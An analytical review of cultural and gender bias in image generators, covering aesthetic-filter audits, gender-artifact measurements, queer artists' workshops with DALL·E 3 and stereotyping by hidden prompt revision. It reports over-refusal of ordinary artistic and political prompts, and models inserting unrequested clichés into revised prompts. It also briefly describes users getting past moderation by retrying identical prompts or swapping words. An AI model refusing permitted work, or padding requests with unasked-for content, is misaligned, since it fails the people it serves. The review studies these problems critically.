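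That caution applies to the other terms too. A caption with the word "Buddhist" may belong to a photograph of a temple at sunrise, and the predictor gives high scores to landscapes and city views regardless of religion. The caption audit shows which words go with high scores, but not whether the people in the pictures affected those scores.

### Oil paintings pass and objects fail

Museum records give better information about what each picture contains. For the second audit, Taylor and colleagues scored 249,351 public-domain images from the Met. Only 177 reached 6.5, among them 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours and 15 photographs. These are some of the departments:

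| Department | Images | Median score | Scoring 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.41 | 15 |
| Drawings and Prints | 60,889 | 5.06 | 13 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 60 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 49 |
| Arts of Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 |
| Medieval Art | 6,887 | 4.70 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0 |
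| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.30 | 0 |

Taylor and colleagues attribute this to an "imperial gaze", a term they take from the film scholar E. Ann Kaplan for judging art by white, Western tastes. They correctly point out that no African, Oceanian, Native American, Islamic, Egyptian or West Asian work reached 6.5, but no work in the Greek and Roman or medieval departments did either. Greek and Roman art, which European academies held up as a model for centuries, has the lowest median score in the museum.

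A cutoff of 6 leaves more images to compare. The last column below shows how many of the 6,191 images from Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania would pass at each department's pass rate.

| Department | Scoring 6 or more | Rate | Expected among 6,191 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 483 of 2,289 | 21.1% | 1,306 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 12 of 37,709 | 0.032% | 2.0 |
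| Greek and Roman Art | 7 of 30,011 | 0.023% | 1.4 |
| Arts of Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 0 of 6,191 | 0% | 0 |

A count of zero would be extremely unlikely at the pass rate for European paintings, but unremarkable at the rate for European sculpture and decorative arts, where the chance of seeing no passes would be about 14%. Both departments are European, yet the paintings pass about 660 times as often as the objects. Medium may therefore explain much of what looks like a gap between cultures. Taylor and colleagues partly allow for this when they note that the predictor favours flat, figurative art.

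Flatness can't be the whole explanation. The Drawings and Prints department is flat and mostly Western, but only one image in 4,700 reached 6.5, compared with one in 510 in Asian Art. Colour may matter. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) sorted 39 million images by the score and found that those with little colour or a lot of text ranked lowest, though it considered the score a good match for human perception overall. Many European prints are black and white, but a lack of colour or a lot of text would also count against Chinese ink paintings and manuscript pages in the Islamic department. The number of Asian Art images that reached 6.5 equals the number of Japanese woodblock prints that did, so apparently no Chinese or Indian painting reached it.

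Even if medium fully explained the differences in scores, the filter would still affect some cultures more than others. A filter that rejects photographs of objects removes some European art but leaves the oil paintings, while it removes nearly everything from a tradition whose main works are masks, textiles and vessels. The cause of the low scores matters mainly for choosing a remedy. If masks score low because museums photograph them against plain backgrounds, pictures of the same masks in performance might pass, at least where the owners permit such pictures. If masks score low because their forms were rare among the rated images, better photographs would not help.

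Comparing sculpture with sculpture and landscape with landscape across cultures would separate these causes. *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models* (2026) used a similar control to study the quality of critiques that models write about Chinese and Western art. Critiques of Western art scored 0.74 standard deviations higher, and 0.93 higher when only landscapes were counted. The result concerns text rather than the predictor, but it suggests that a cultural gap may remain when genre is held constant.

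For Stable Diffusion, the median scores are more relevant than the handful of images at the top. With a cutoff score of 5, more than half of the images in European Paintings and in Photographs would pass, but fewer than half of those in Asian, Islamic, African, or Greek and Roman art would. How much this harms a model is uncertain. Under the logarithmic rule that Udandarao and colleagues found, losing two-thirds of a tradition's images lowers performance about half as much as losing nine-tenths. Museum photographs may also differ from pictures of the same traditions on the open web. Taylor and colleagues did not train one generator with the filter and another without it, so the effect on generated art is an inference.

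### Hokusai, Hiroshige and two painters of Paris

The Japanese prints complicate the claim of a Western gaze. Of the 60 that reached a score of 6.5, Hokusai designed 32 and Hiroshige 23. Taylor and colleagues answer that Western artists have had a racist fascination with "eastern" aesthetics for centuries, so a liking for these prints is itself a Western taste. Van Gogh's copies of Hiroshige in oils lend this some support. But low scores for Japanese prints would also have counted as Western bias, so the theory would fit either result. It also doesn't explain why no porcelain reached 6.5, since Europeans collected Chinese porcelain at least as eagerly as Japanese prints.

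A preference for landscapes is a simpler explanation for the prints. Both men are famous for views of places. The American landscape painters William Trost Richards and Albert Bierstadt also rank among the six artists with the most images above 6.5.

The third audit, of 81,444 works from WikiArt, fits this reading. Among genres, 11.7% of cityscapes scored at least 6.5, the highest share, followed by 4.9% of portraits and 3.8% of landscapes. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings did. Among styles, 5.9% of Realist works passed, compared with 0.5% of Cubist works and no Abstract Expressionist works. Works by Picasso, Warhol and Dalí scored lower than those by Edouard Cortès and Antoine Blanchard, two far less influential painters of French street scenes. Because the collection is mainly Western, it is better suited to testing for stylistic bias than for cultural bias.

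Cortès and Blanchard also account for much of the result for cityscapes. The predictor gave 6.5 or more to 208 of Cortès's 214 works and 168 of Blanchard's 170. If WikiArt labels nearly all of these as cityscapes, they painted about 70% of the cityscapes that passed, and the pass rate without them is roughly 3.9%, about the same as for landscapes. The predictor may respond strongly to something in their wet, lamplit boulevards and have no general preference for cities.

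Taylor and colleagues propose that the score is better seen as a measure of photorealism. That would explain why abstract art is rejected, but not why Hokusai's prints, with their flat colours and strong outlines, score well. After looking at a small set of examples, Baidu's developers complained that the predictor overrates casual snapshots, AI-made images and anime, which isn't photorealistic either. The high-scoring art might be better described as recognisable scenes in attractive colours, though nobody has tested this.

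### Women, nudes and the male gaze

Taylor and colleagues also take the positive PMI for women as evidence that the predictor reproduces the male gaze. They draw on the critic John Berger, who argued that Western painters depicted women to flatter a spectator they assumed was male. Berger's main example was the nude, so WikiArt's nudes should score high if the predictor has learned the taste he described, but they score low.

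This weakens a simple version of the claim but doesn't refute it. Many of WikiArt's nudes are modern, and modern styles tend to score low whatever the subject, so nudes should be compared with portraits in the same style. The people who rated the training images may also have enjoyed pictures of clothed women and disapproved of nudity, which could still be called a male gaze, though a different one from Berger's.

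Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, came closer to a controlled test. They took 100 photographs of faces, used software to change one feature at a time, and scored the 16,000 results. For LAION's predictor, the features that correlated most strongly with a high score were blond hair (0.37), a pointy nose, earrings and arched eyebrows, while a moustache correlated with a low score. Mannering and colleagues saw no clear pattern in this list, but earrings, arched eyebrows and the lack of a moustache suggest faces that viewers would take for women's. Attractiveness was not among the top five features for LAION's predictor, but it came first for four of the five newer scorers they tested, all trained on people's choices between generated images.

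*The Rise of Opinionated Models* (2025) quotes the developer Krea, which found LAION's predictor biased towards women, blurry backgrounds and soft textures. Those features occur together in flattering portrait photographs, which often show women. The score may respond to that kind of photograph more than to women as such. Either way, a dataset filtered by the score would contain more women, mostly in one kind of picture.

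### Whose ratings went into the score

Taylor and colleagues also traced the predictor's origins through blog posts, code, data files and an unlisted video in which Schuhmann explains how he made it. He trained it on three sets of rated images.

| Set | Images | Mean ratings per image | Who gave the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Visual Analysis (AVA) | 255,530 | 210.1 | Members of DPChallenge, an English-language photo-contest site |
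| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (SAC) | 146,372 | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts, rating generated images |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 1.48 | 18 volunteers |

In SAC, the 50 most active people gave 87.4% of the ratings. Its creator, John David Pressman, warned that participants were largely Western and educated, and that their taste would lean towards "STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric". Schuhmann added the logos to help the model judge images that contain text. He included each dataset once, so a generated picture rated by one participant counted as much as a photograph with 200 votes.

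The ratings also measure different things. DPChallenge members voted on how good a photograph was for a contest with a set theme, whereas the other raters judged each image by itself. Photographs for themes such as fear received lower marks on average, so a model trained on the pooled marks can learn to give frightening pictures lower scores. The AVA dataset includes the full spread of votes for each photograph, and the paper introducing it reports that unconventional pictures divided the voters. Schuhmann used only the average, so a picture that some people love and others hate can get the same score as one that everybody finds mediocre.

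Some more complex networks predicted the ratings with slightly smaller errors, but Schuhmann chose the weighted sum because its ranking of LAION images looked best to him. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor follows the taste of one white, Western man. That seems overstated, since contest voters supplied about 54 million ratings and Schuhmann chose among ways of fitting them. Nobody has measured how much his choice affected the result.

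About 60% of the training images are contest photographs, which could explain the high scores for realistic scenes. Baidu's developers attribute the high scores for anime to the AI-made images. But both explanations are inferred from comparing the makeup of the training data with the scores. A weighted sum takes very little compute to train, so researchers could fit it to each of the three sets separately and see which biases remain.

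### One number or several

Taylor and colleagues argue that any single number for beauty will impose somebody's taste, so they propose several measures that describe a picture without ranking it. A developer could record how photorealistic an image is, whether it has motion blur or which visual culture it belongs to, and then state which of these qualities a model favours. AVA already had labels for 14 photographic styles. Taylor and colleagues doubt that companies will adopt the idea, because a firm that wants to call its model the best has little reason to say that it is best only for certain tastes.

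Developers still need some way to remove junk from web data. *LACON* (2026) partly addresses this by keeping the unfiltered images and giving the model each one's score as a label during training. A low-scoring mask then still contributes to what the model learns, but a user who asks for high quality would get images that reflect the same narrow taste. Baidu's developers instead sort images into 10,000 categories and sample from each, so that each image is judged mainly against others of its kind. However, they give more weight to categories with higher average scores, which could put objects at a disadvantage again.

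The argument now extends to reward models, newer scorers that developers use to steer generators as well as to filter data. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, asked for pictures that were deliberately dark, distorted or unpleasant, and tested whether scorers could identify which of two pictures matched the request. CLIP chose correctly 91% of the time, but HPSv3, a scorer trained on human preferences, did so only 38% of the time. Its scores evidently depended more on prettiness than on whether the picture matched the request. HPSv3 also gave about 10,000 real paintings an average score of 5.86, lower than the scores of most image generators on its own leaderboard. This comparison is weaker evidence because the paintings and the generated pictures had different subjects and captions.

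A default that pleases most people can be defended as sensible, and Guo and colleagues accept that most people's preferences can be averaged. They object when the average overrides an explicit request, and they note that Google's Nano Banana can produce both conventional and deliberately ugly pictures. Newer scorers can also be worse than LAION's in other respects. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports that optimising pictures for two of them turned people of various ethnicities white.

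Taylor and colleagues caution that being included in the training data can be a harm, although all of these proposals rest on the assumption that it is worth having. The 25 most common web domains supply about 52% of the images scoring 6.5 or more, and they include DeviantArt, Redbubble, SmugMug and 500px, where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work. The filter thus selects heavily from people who have been losing work to image generators. The members of DPChallenge never agreed to the use of their photographs or votes. Increasing women's share of the data may make it easier to generate sexual images of them without their consent, although Taylor and colleagues did not test this.

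## Women and queer people in generated art styles

In the audit of the aesthetic filter, captions that mentioned women passed more often than average and captions that mentioned LGBTQ+ people less often, but the audit covered only the training data. *Gender Artifacts from Art History to Text-to-Image Generation* (Riccio, Doh and colleagues, 2026) compares men and women in 19 historical styles with men and women that two image generators produced in the same styles, and concludes that the generators tend to enlarge gender differences. Its measurements sort everyone into two genders and don't show whether anyone objects to the results. A workshop study with queer artists addresses some of what these measurements leave out.

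### Pairing 18,631 artworks with generated versions

The dataset, StyleGender, has about 74,000 images in three parts. The first consists of 18,631 historical works from WikiArt, 8,074 of men and 10,557 of women. The researchers searched for tags such as "female-portraits" and "kings", then removed by hand any picture that had no people or clearly mixed the two genders. All the styles are Western except ukiyo-e. Many ukiyo-e prints portray *onnagata*, male kabuki actors who specialised in women's roles, and neither gender label fits them well.

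The second part has 19,000 pictures made from simple prompts, 500 in each style from each of two models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev. A typical prompt asks for "a painting of a female character, full body, facing forward" in a named style. Half of the prompts ask for men. Every style has the same mix of viewpoints and poses, so the sets of prompts differ only in the words for gender and style, apart from a small wording change for Pop Art.

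For the third part, each image generator made a version of every historical work. A vision-language model first described the original, including the clothing, pose, setting, colours and lighting. The researchers deleted any mention of a style or period, replaced vague words such as "figure" with "woman" or "man", and added the name of the style at the end. For Velázquez's *Immaculate Conception*, the image generators received a description of the scene and the word "Baroque", but not the painter's name. So if Rococo painters often put women in gardens, the generated Rococo women should appear in gardens about as often.

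### Guessing the sitter's gender from what is left

Riccio and colleagues measure "gender artifacts", a term from *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (Meister, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). A gender artifact is a visual cue that correlates with gender and that a program can learn and a person can interpret. Meister and colleagues showed that even the average red, green and blue values of a photograph are enough to tell pictures of men from pictures of women somewhat better than chance, probably because many of the men were on grassy sports fields and many of the women were close to the camera.

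In an invented example, painters working in one style show men standing outdoors under a dark sky and women sitting indoors beside a pale curtain. If you cover the figure with a grey rectangle, the curtain still suggests a woman. If you also paint over the background, a tall rectangle still suggests a standing man. Even if you shrink the whole picture to a single pixel, a dark pixel suggests a man.

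The two measures turn this kind of guess into a score. A program converts each altered picture into a CLIP embedding, finds the five most similar pictures in the same set and guesses the gender that most of them have. Its balanced accuracy is the average of the share of women and the share of men it identifies correctly. If it is right about 70% of the women and 60% of the men, it scores 0.65. Guessing at random would score 0.5.

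PixelSGA measures what colour and rough layout give away:

1. Shrink every picture to 14 × 14, 7 × 7, 4 × 4, 2 × 2 and 1 × 1 pixels.
2. Make a colour, a greyscale and a black-and-white version at each size.
3. At each size, keep the highest accuracy among the three versions.
4. Average the five results.

For Neoclassical works, the five accuracies are 0.79, 0.70, 0.69, 0.64 and 0.65 (the last from just a single pixel), which gives a PixelSGA of 0.69.

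MaskSGA is the average of two accuracies, one with the people covered and one with the background painted over as well. For Art Nouveau these are 0.73 and 0.53, so almost all of the information was in the surroundings. For Neoclassicism they are 0.65 and 0.62, so the size and position of the figure were nearly as informative as the whole setting.

Both measures have flaws that matter for low scores. Keeping the best of three versions pushes PixelSGA slightly above 0.5 even when there is nothing to detect. The rectangles also covered only about 80% of the area that people had marked by hand, so parts of a skirt or beard may sometimes have been left uncovered.

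### Scores for paintings and for their generated versions

The table compares the historical works with the versions generated from their descriptions. The scores come from averaging the accuracies in the study's appendix.

| Style | PixelSGA: historical | Stable Diffusion | FLUX | MaskSGA: historical | Stable Diffusion | FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neoclassicism | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
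| Art Nouveau | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Rococo | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Ukiyo-e | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Pop Art | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Orientalism | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Baroque | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Symbolism | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Average of all 19 styles | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

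The first finding, that gender shapes the look of historical art, seems secure for most styles. Riccio and colleagues' Neoclassical examples differ in brightness, setting, clothing and pose depending on whether the subject is a man or a woman. The result for Symbolism is close to chance. This may be partly because Symbolist painters such as Gustave Moreau were known for androgynous figures, though unreliable labels would have the same effect.

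The second finding is that style words carry these patterns into generated pictures, but the simple-prompt results only partly support it. The style word does affect how differently a model depicts men and women. Stable Diffusion's PixelSGA ranged from 0.63 for Cubism to 0.79 for Rococo, and FLUX's from 0.67 for Art Nouveau to 0.78 for Contemporary Realism. But it is doubtful that these differences match those in the historical works. Art Nouveau has one of the two highest scores among the historical works and the lowest in FLUX. Across the 19 styles, the rank correlation between the historical and simple-prompt scores is only about 0.36 for Stable Diffusion and 0.28 for FLUX, too weak to rule out chance with so few styles.

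The correlations rise to 0.61 and 0.81 with the detailed descriptions. But those descriptions list the clothes, settings and lighting of real paintings, so much of the historical pattern may have come from them.

Some of the difference between men and women may not come from style. In *Strike a POSE*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) prompted four generators, including versions of Stable Diffusion and FLUX, for realistic photographs of a man and a woman in the same job, starting from the same random noise. The man usually did the work while the woman posed or smiled at the camera. The woman also looked younger in 79 of 80 combinations of job and model. In plain portraits that named no job, the difference in posture disappeared, but women had bare shoulders far more often than men. Riccio and colleagues' simple prompts also name no job. A set of prompts with no style word would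 have shown how much of the gap the models produce without one.

### Reproduction and amplification

The third finding is that the models amplify the historical bias: the men and women in their images differ more than those in the original works. PixelSGA was higher than in the historical works in all 19 styles for FLUX and in 15 for Stable Diffusion, though only slightly in two of those 15. The increase was largest for Rococo. MaskSGA was less consistent and fell in both models for Orientalism, Pop Art, Cubism and Contemporary Realism.

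A high score for generated pictures can't show amplification by itself, because the prompts may have asked for different things from what the painters painted. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, showed how badly this can mislead. They compared the share of women in Stable Diffusion's pictures of an occupation (G) with the share in the training images for that occupation (T):

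amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

In one example, women appear in 25% of the training images of engineers but only 10% of the generated ones, a bias amplification of 15 percentage points. But people who write captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions mentioned it for 68% of the female mechanics and only 30% of the male ones. Because the prompt "engineer" doesn't specify gender, the fair comparison is with training images whose captions don't either. Only 10% of the engineers in those images are women, so the amplification is zero. Across 62 occupations, matching the captions to the prompts in this and other ways cut the average amplification from 12.57 points to 4.35.

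StyleGender's third part, which matches the pictures one by one, has the same purpose. It largely answers the objection that the generated Rococo women look more feminine because the prompts asked for portraits, while the painters also did crowded outdoor scenes.

However, the comparison is with WikiArt, not the models' training data, which may include posters, book covers and fan art labelled "Rococo". If those are more heavily gendered than the paintings, the models could be reproducing their training data accurately while amplifying the gender patterns of art history. According to *How I Met Your Bias* (2025), changing the settings used during generation can also raise or lower a diffusion model's bias without retraining.

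The rise could also come from the generated pictures being more alike. If a model gives nearly every Rococo woman the same pink dress and soft light, a program can recognise her more easily, even if no single picture is more exaggerated than a Boucher. There is a hint of this in the results for unaltered pictures, where the program guessed the sitter's gender correctly in 83% of the Symbolist originals but about 95% of the generated versions. The models seem to have turned ambiguous figures into clear men and women, which would be flattening in the sense used here and a loss for anyone who values the ambiguity.

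### Thirteen queer artists and DALL·E 3

*Un-Straightening Generative AI* (Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of thirteen artists in the United States who identify as queer. The artists had free use of GPT-4 and DALL·E 3 for five weeks in 2024 and discussed the results in weekly online workshops. They included poets, painters, sculptors, textile artists and a performance artist, and at least five were transgender or non-binary. OpenAI's moderation system rejected 401 of their 2,092 image prompts, or about one in five.

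One artist wanted a sphinx in the style of Gustave Moreau, whose sphinx has bare breasts. The system rejected "gustave moreau painting of oedipus and the sphinx" twice and accepted the same words the third time, but she never got what she called "a proper sphinx". A painter of homoerotic art entered the word "intimacy" 24 times. The system refused five times, and none of the pictures it produced showed a same-sex couple. When others asked for "a queer person", the pictures mostly showed someone young, thin, masculine and covered in rainbows.

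Some of the norms concerned style. The performance artist wanted something haunting and asymmetrical and complained that everything came out "pristine and pretty". Another participant asked for a tornado, and the result also included butterflies. A Native American artist tried to produce pots like those of Juan Quezada, the Mexican potter of Mata Ortiz, whose designs are highly asymmetrical. DALL·E 3 filled the empty space with repeated patterns, even when the prompt explicitly ruled out repetition.

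The artists got around the moderation more often than they got around the style. The simplest way was to try again, and 1,499 of the 2,092 attempts used a prompt that someone entered more than once. One artist asked for two loaves of bread in the style of Tom of Finland, who drew muscular gay men. Another found that the system blocked "cop" but allowed "police officer", and built up a satirical picture from there. The performance artist had GPT-4 rewrite a prompt over seven turns to make the composition less symmetrical and less clichéd, but this didn't work. Several people found the tools useful for cover letters, client emails and reference pictures, where a bland, tidy result is desirable.

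Taylor and colleagues also found that "female" was among the 40 words most associated with rejection, and "male" was among the 40 most associated with acceptance. This fits what the artists reported, but "banana" and "knight" are also on the rejection list. One participant entered 713 prompts, so the lists partly reflect what a few people kept trying to make.

Nobody can now repeat the experiment with the same model. OpenAI's *Deprecation Reminder* announced that DALL·E 2 and 3 would shut down on May 12, 2026, and Notebookcheck confirms that developers lost access to both that day. The end of DALL·E 2 is also a loss in itself, because some participants had preferred older models for their stranger pictures. Similar restrictions remain in other systems. According to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), ChatGPT still limited erotic content in September 2026,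 after OpenAI had repeatedly postponed an adult mode. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites audits of ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash that found stricter moderation of sexual and female-specific content than of violent or male-specific content.

Some queer artists object to how generative AI is trained, which neither better moderation nor perfect depictions of queer people would address. Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, interviewed 15 queer artists, eight of whom never used generative AI. Many objected that companies had trained models on artists' work without consent, and one had stopped putting art online. The interviews took place in 2024 with artists who volunteered, so the results can't show how common these views are.

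### Should a Baroque picture have Baroque gender roles?

By both of Riccio and colleagues' measures, the historical Baroque works are among the least gendered in the dataset, and the generated versions are clearly more gendered. Fidelity to the style is therefore a poor defence of these models. A good pastiche does keep Baroque conventions for showing men and women, but a more faithful one would have made the sitter's gender harder to guess from colour, layout and setting. The excessive sharpness that Asperti and colleagues found in Baroque imitations is also unfaithful to the style.

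Baroque artists painted women in more than one way. Artemisia Gentileschi, for example, painted Judith with her sleeves rolled up, cutting off a general's head. A model that gives every Baroque woman the most common pose and lighting leaves out the exceptions, including some by the period's few well-known women painters.

Fidelity is the right standard when a picture is meant to teach people about the past, as in a textbook or a museum display. A picture of a 17th-century guild that shows half the members as women would mislead students about who held power. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) found that instructions to diversify made pictures of historical events less accurate. Even without such instructions, models often produce implausible demographics, as De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) report in *Synthetic History*.

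Historical accuracy is the wrong standard when someone borrows a style for its look. A person who wants a Baroque portrait of a colleague who is an engineer probably wants the dark background and candlelight, not a 17th-century view of what women do. A method from Chakraborty and colleagues might help. During the first steps of generation, when the layout takes shape, the model follows the average of its predictions for "man" and "woman", then switches to the word in the prompt. In their photographs, this removed 58–72% of the gap between men and women that came with the job, and at least 95% of the pictures still showed the requested gender. They haven't tried it on paintings, and in a textbook illustration, where historical accuracy matters, it would remove differences that ought to stay.

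It is unclear from a prompt such as "a Baroque painting of a woman" which of the two the user wants. It is reasonable to require at least that the generated images be no more gendered than the originals and vary about as much. StyleGender makes it possible to check the first requirement.

The queer artists' complaints don't fit a choice between fidelity and fairness. Moreau's sphinx and Quezada's pots would both have come out better if DALL·E 3 had been more faithful. A copy can also be faithful in style and still misrepresent the work. Keith Haring left one of his last works, *Unfinished Painting*, incomplete to represent how AIDS interrupts lives. In late 2023 someone posted a version completed by a generator, which drew an angry response. Matching Haring's lines more closely would not have helped, because he had left the canvas empty on purpose.

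## How automatic prompt rewriting adds cultural stereotypes

The queer artists who tried DALL·E 3 wrote their own prompts, but the system normally replaced a user's prompt with a longer one before making a picture. A language model adds detail to the prompt and sometimes translates it, a step that Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) call prompt revision. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, they test this step in three commercial systems and conclude that it adds cultural stereotypes before the image model runs.

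In one prompt, they asked DALL·E 3 in Arabic for a picture of a person doing sports in Egypt. The language model turned this into an English description of someone of Egyptian descent running beside the Nile in Cairo, in light sportswear, with the pyramids in the background. The image model received only this description, so a picture that matched it had to include pyramids the user never requested. The web interface doesn't show users the revised prompt, though developers can usually read it through the programming interface.

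Companies revise prompts partly because short requests leave many details open. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* explains that the company's cloud service rewrites DALL·E 3 prompts to make pictures safer, more diverse and more detailed. In its example, the rewrite adds a sunset, the Space Needle and Mount Rainier to a request for a watercolour of the Seattle skyline. According to OpenAI's *Image generation*, a language model also revises prompts automatically for the newer GPT Image models.

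Revision can add clichés about artists as well as places. In an example from Google's *Use prompt rewriter*, a user asks for an oil painting of a raccoon in formal clothes in the style of Van Gogh. Both revisions by Google's language model specify thick brushstrokes, swirls and a background of blue, yellow and green. Xing and colleagues counted much the same clichés in open models' imitations of Van Gogh. In a commercial system, some of these clichés could come from the revised prompt rather than from what the image model learned about Van Gogh.

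Rewritten prompts can also reflect developers' efforts to make images more diverse. For the prompt "a family", DALL·E 3's language model described an East Asian mother and a white father having a picnic with a Black daughter, a South Asian son and a Middle Eastern toddler. Efforts to increase diversity failed more publicly in 2024, when Google's Gemini produced implausible pictures of historical figures. Developers therefore partly design what such a system shows when a prompt doesn't specify people's identities.

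### 8,960 everyday prompts

To compare places, Urman and colleagues built a set of prompts called WORLDVIEW. It starts from 280 short English descriptions of everyday subjects, such as "a living room", with 20 in each of 14 domains, including housing, work, religion, politics and fashion. Researchers from 12 national backgrounds helped write the descriptions to avoid assuming a Western setting.

Each of the 280 descriptions appears once without a place and once for each of 31 pairings of a language with a country or territory, which makes 8,960 prompts. The Italian version, for example, asks in Italian for a living room in Italy. Some places appear in more than one language, such as Switzerland (German, French and Italian) and Finland (Finnish and Swedish). Native speakers checked every translation, which limited the choice of places. Cameroon is the only country from sub-Saharan Africa,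 Mexico is the only one from Latin America, and there are none from Southeast Asia.

Urman and colleagues ran the prompts on DALL·E 3 in January 2025, Google's Imagen 4 in March 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026. Imagen produced a picture for every prompt. DALL·E 3 refused 72% of the political prompts about mainland China, 66% of those about Taiwan and 50% of the Russian-language ones about Russia. It refused fewer than 17% of the political prompts about the English-speaking countries.

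### Distance from the default

The first score, markedness, measures how much the revised prompt changes when the user names a place. A program turns two revised prompts into embeddings, one for the description without a place and one for the same description with a place, and compares them:

markedness = 1 − cos(embedding without place, embedding with place)

If the cosine is 0.75, markedness is 0.25. A living room in Egypt ought to differ from one with no country specified, so a high score isn't a fault in itself. Urman and colleagues were looking for places that the systems treat very differently from others.

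The United States had the lowest average in all three systems (0.21 to 0.31), followed by the United Kingdom (0.24 to 0.35) and then Germany. Finnish prompts about Finland scored highest, reaching 0.47 in DALL·E 3, and Middle Eastern and North African places were close behind. Urman and colleagues conclude that the United States is closest to the unmarked default.

The ranking reflects language as well as country, because only the prompts for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India were in English. Some of Finland's distance from the default could therefore come from translation. Among those four countries, which share a prompt language, the United States is still closest to the default.

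It is also unclear how small a score can get. Microsoft points out that a language model revises the same prompt differently each time, so two revisions of "a lawyer" would differ even if neither named a country. If the usual distance between them were 0.20, naming the United States would hardly matter, but at 0.05 it would matter quite a bit. Urman and colleagues requested up to five DALL·E 3 pictures for each prompt, so they could probably estimate this distance from their own data. The estimate would affect how to read the scores more than it would affect the order of the countries.

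### Snow, pyramids and sombreros

Markedness doesn't show whether the added details are varied or repetitive. For the second score, flattening, a program lists the words that the language model inserted, removes place names, and finds words that are frequent for one place and rare for others. The score has two parts:

- Prevalence is the share of a place's different inserted words that count as distinctive, with a cutoff at the top quarter of distinctiveness scores in that system.
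- Spread is the share of prompts whose revisions contain at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words.

flattening = (prevalence + spread) / 2

Swiss and Nordic places scored highest. Switzerland scored above 0.48 in all three languages and all three systems, and Finland reached 0.55 with Swedish prompts in GPT-Image-1.5. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest averages. For the Swiss and Nordic places, the language models added snow, chalets and mountains to prompts on almost any subject. Only 15–22% of the inserted words were distinctive, but 77–96% of the revised prompts contained at least one of the top ten distinctive words.

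| Place | Some of the distinctive inserted words |
|---|---|
| Egypt | pyramid, sphinx, pharaonic, galabeya |
| Finland | snow, pine, birch, lake |
| Mexico | sombrero, mariachi, cactus, papel picado |
| Morocco | zellige, djellaba, riad, tagine |
| Switzerland | alps, chalet, chocolate, fondue |
| United States | suburban, skyscraper, porch, baseball |

Several of these words name crafts. *Papel picado* is Mexican cut paper, and *zellige* is Moroccan mosaic tilework. India's list includes *rangoli*, patterns made on the ground with coloured powder. Mexicans hang papel picado mainly for festivals, so a revision that adds it to an ordinary street uses the look of the craft without its occasion. This loss of contextual knowledge happens in the text, before the system makes an image.

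Some words on the lists are artifacts of text processing. "Opus" ranks high for Australia, presumably because the software reduced the "Opera" in Sydney Opera House to its Latin singular. GPT-Image-1.5 returned 52.6% of its revisions in languages other than English, and translating them into English left fragments such as "henkil", part of the Finnish word for a person, among Finland's top ten. Such fragments can raise a place's spread even without stereotypes. They don't explain Finland's high score, though, because its list for Swedish prompts has no such fragment and shares nine words with the Finnish list.

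### Should the two parts be averaged?

Urman and colleagues write that prevalence and spread indicate flattening only when both are high. They say they chose the arithmetic mean to penalise places where one is high and the other low, but it does the opposite: a high value in one part compensates for a low value in the other. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the two values multiplied together, would penalise the imbalance. Two places with invented values show how much this can matter:

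| | Prevalence | Spread | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place A | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Place B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Place A counts as more flattened with the arithmetic mean and less flattened with the geometric mean. Its values resemble those of the Swiss and Nordic places, so their position at the top of the ranking may depend on which mean is used. Urman and colleagues found that the ranking stays fairly stable with other cutoffs and numbers of top words, but they didn't try another kind of mean.

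Changing the mean would not solve the problem, because prevalence is a doubtful sign of narrowness. A language model that could produce the names of hundreds of Romanian dishes, songs and buildings would insert many distinctive words and get a high prevalence, even though its portrayal of Romania would be rich. Spread is a closer measure of flattening, since it shows whether the same few words turn up whatever the subject. Switzerland and Finland are still clear cases when judged by spread alone.

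### Where Switzerland and Finland fit

According to the study's abstract, the systems heavily mark and flatten non-Western and non-English-speaking places. "Non-English-speaking" fits better than "non-Western". Finland is as far from the default as the Middle Eastern places are, and the systems flatten Switzerland, one of the richest countries in Europe, more than Egypt or Saudi Arabia. They mark some Arabic-speaking places heavily but flatten them only moderately. Language models may have learned about Switzerland largely from travel writing, while texts about Germany cover a wider range of subjects, but nobody has tested this.

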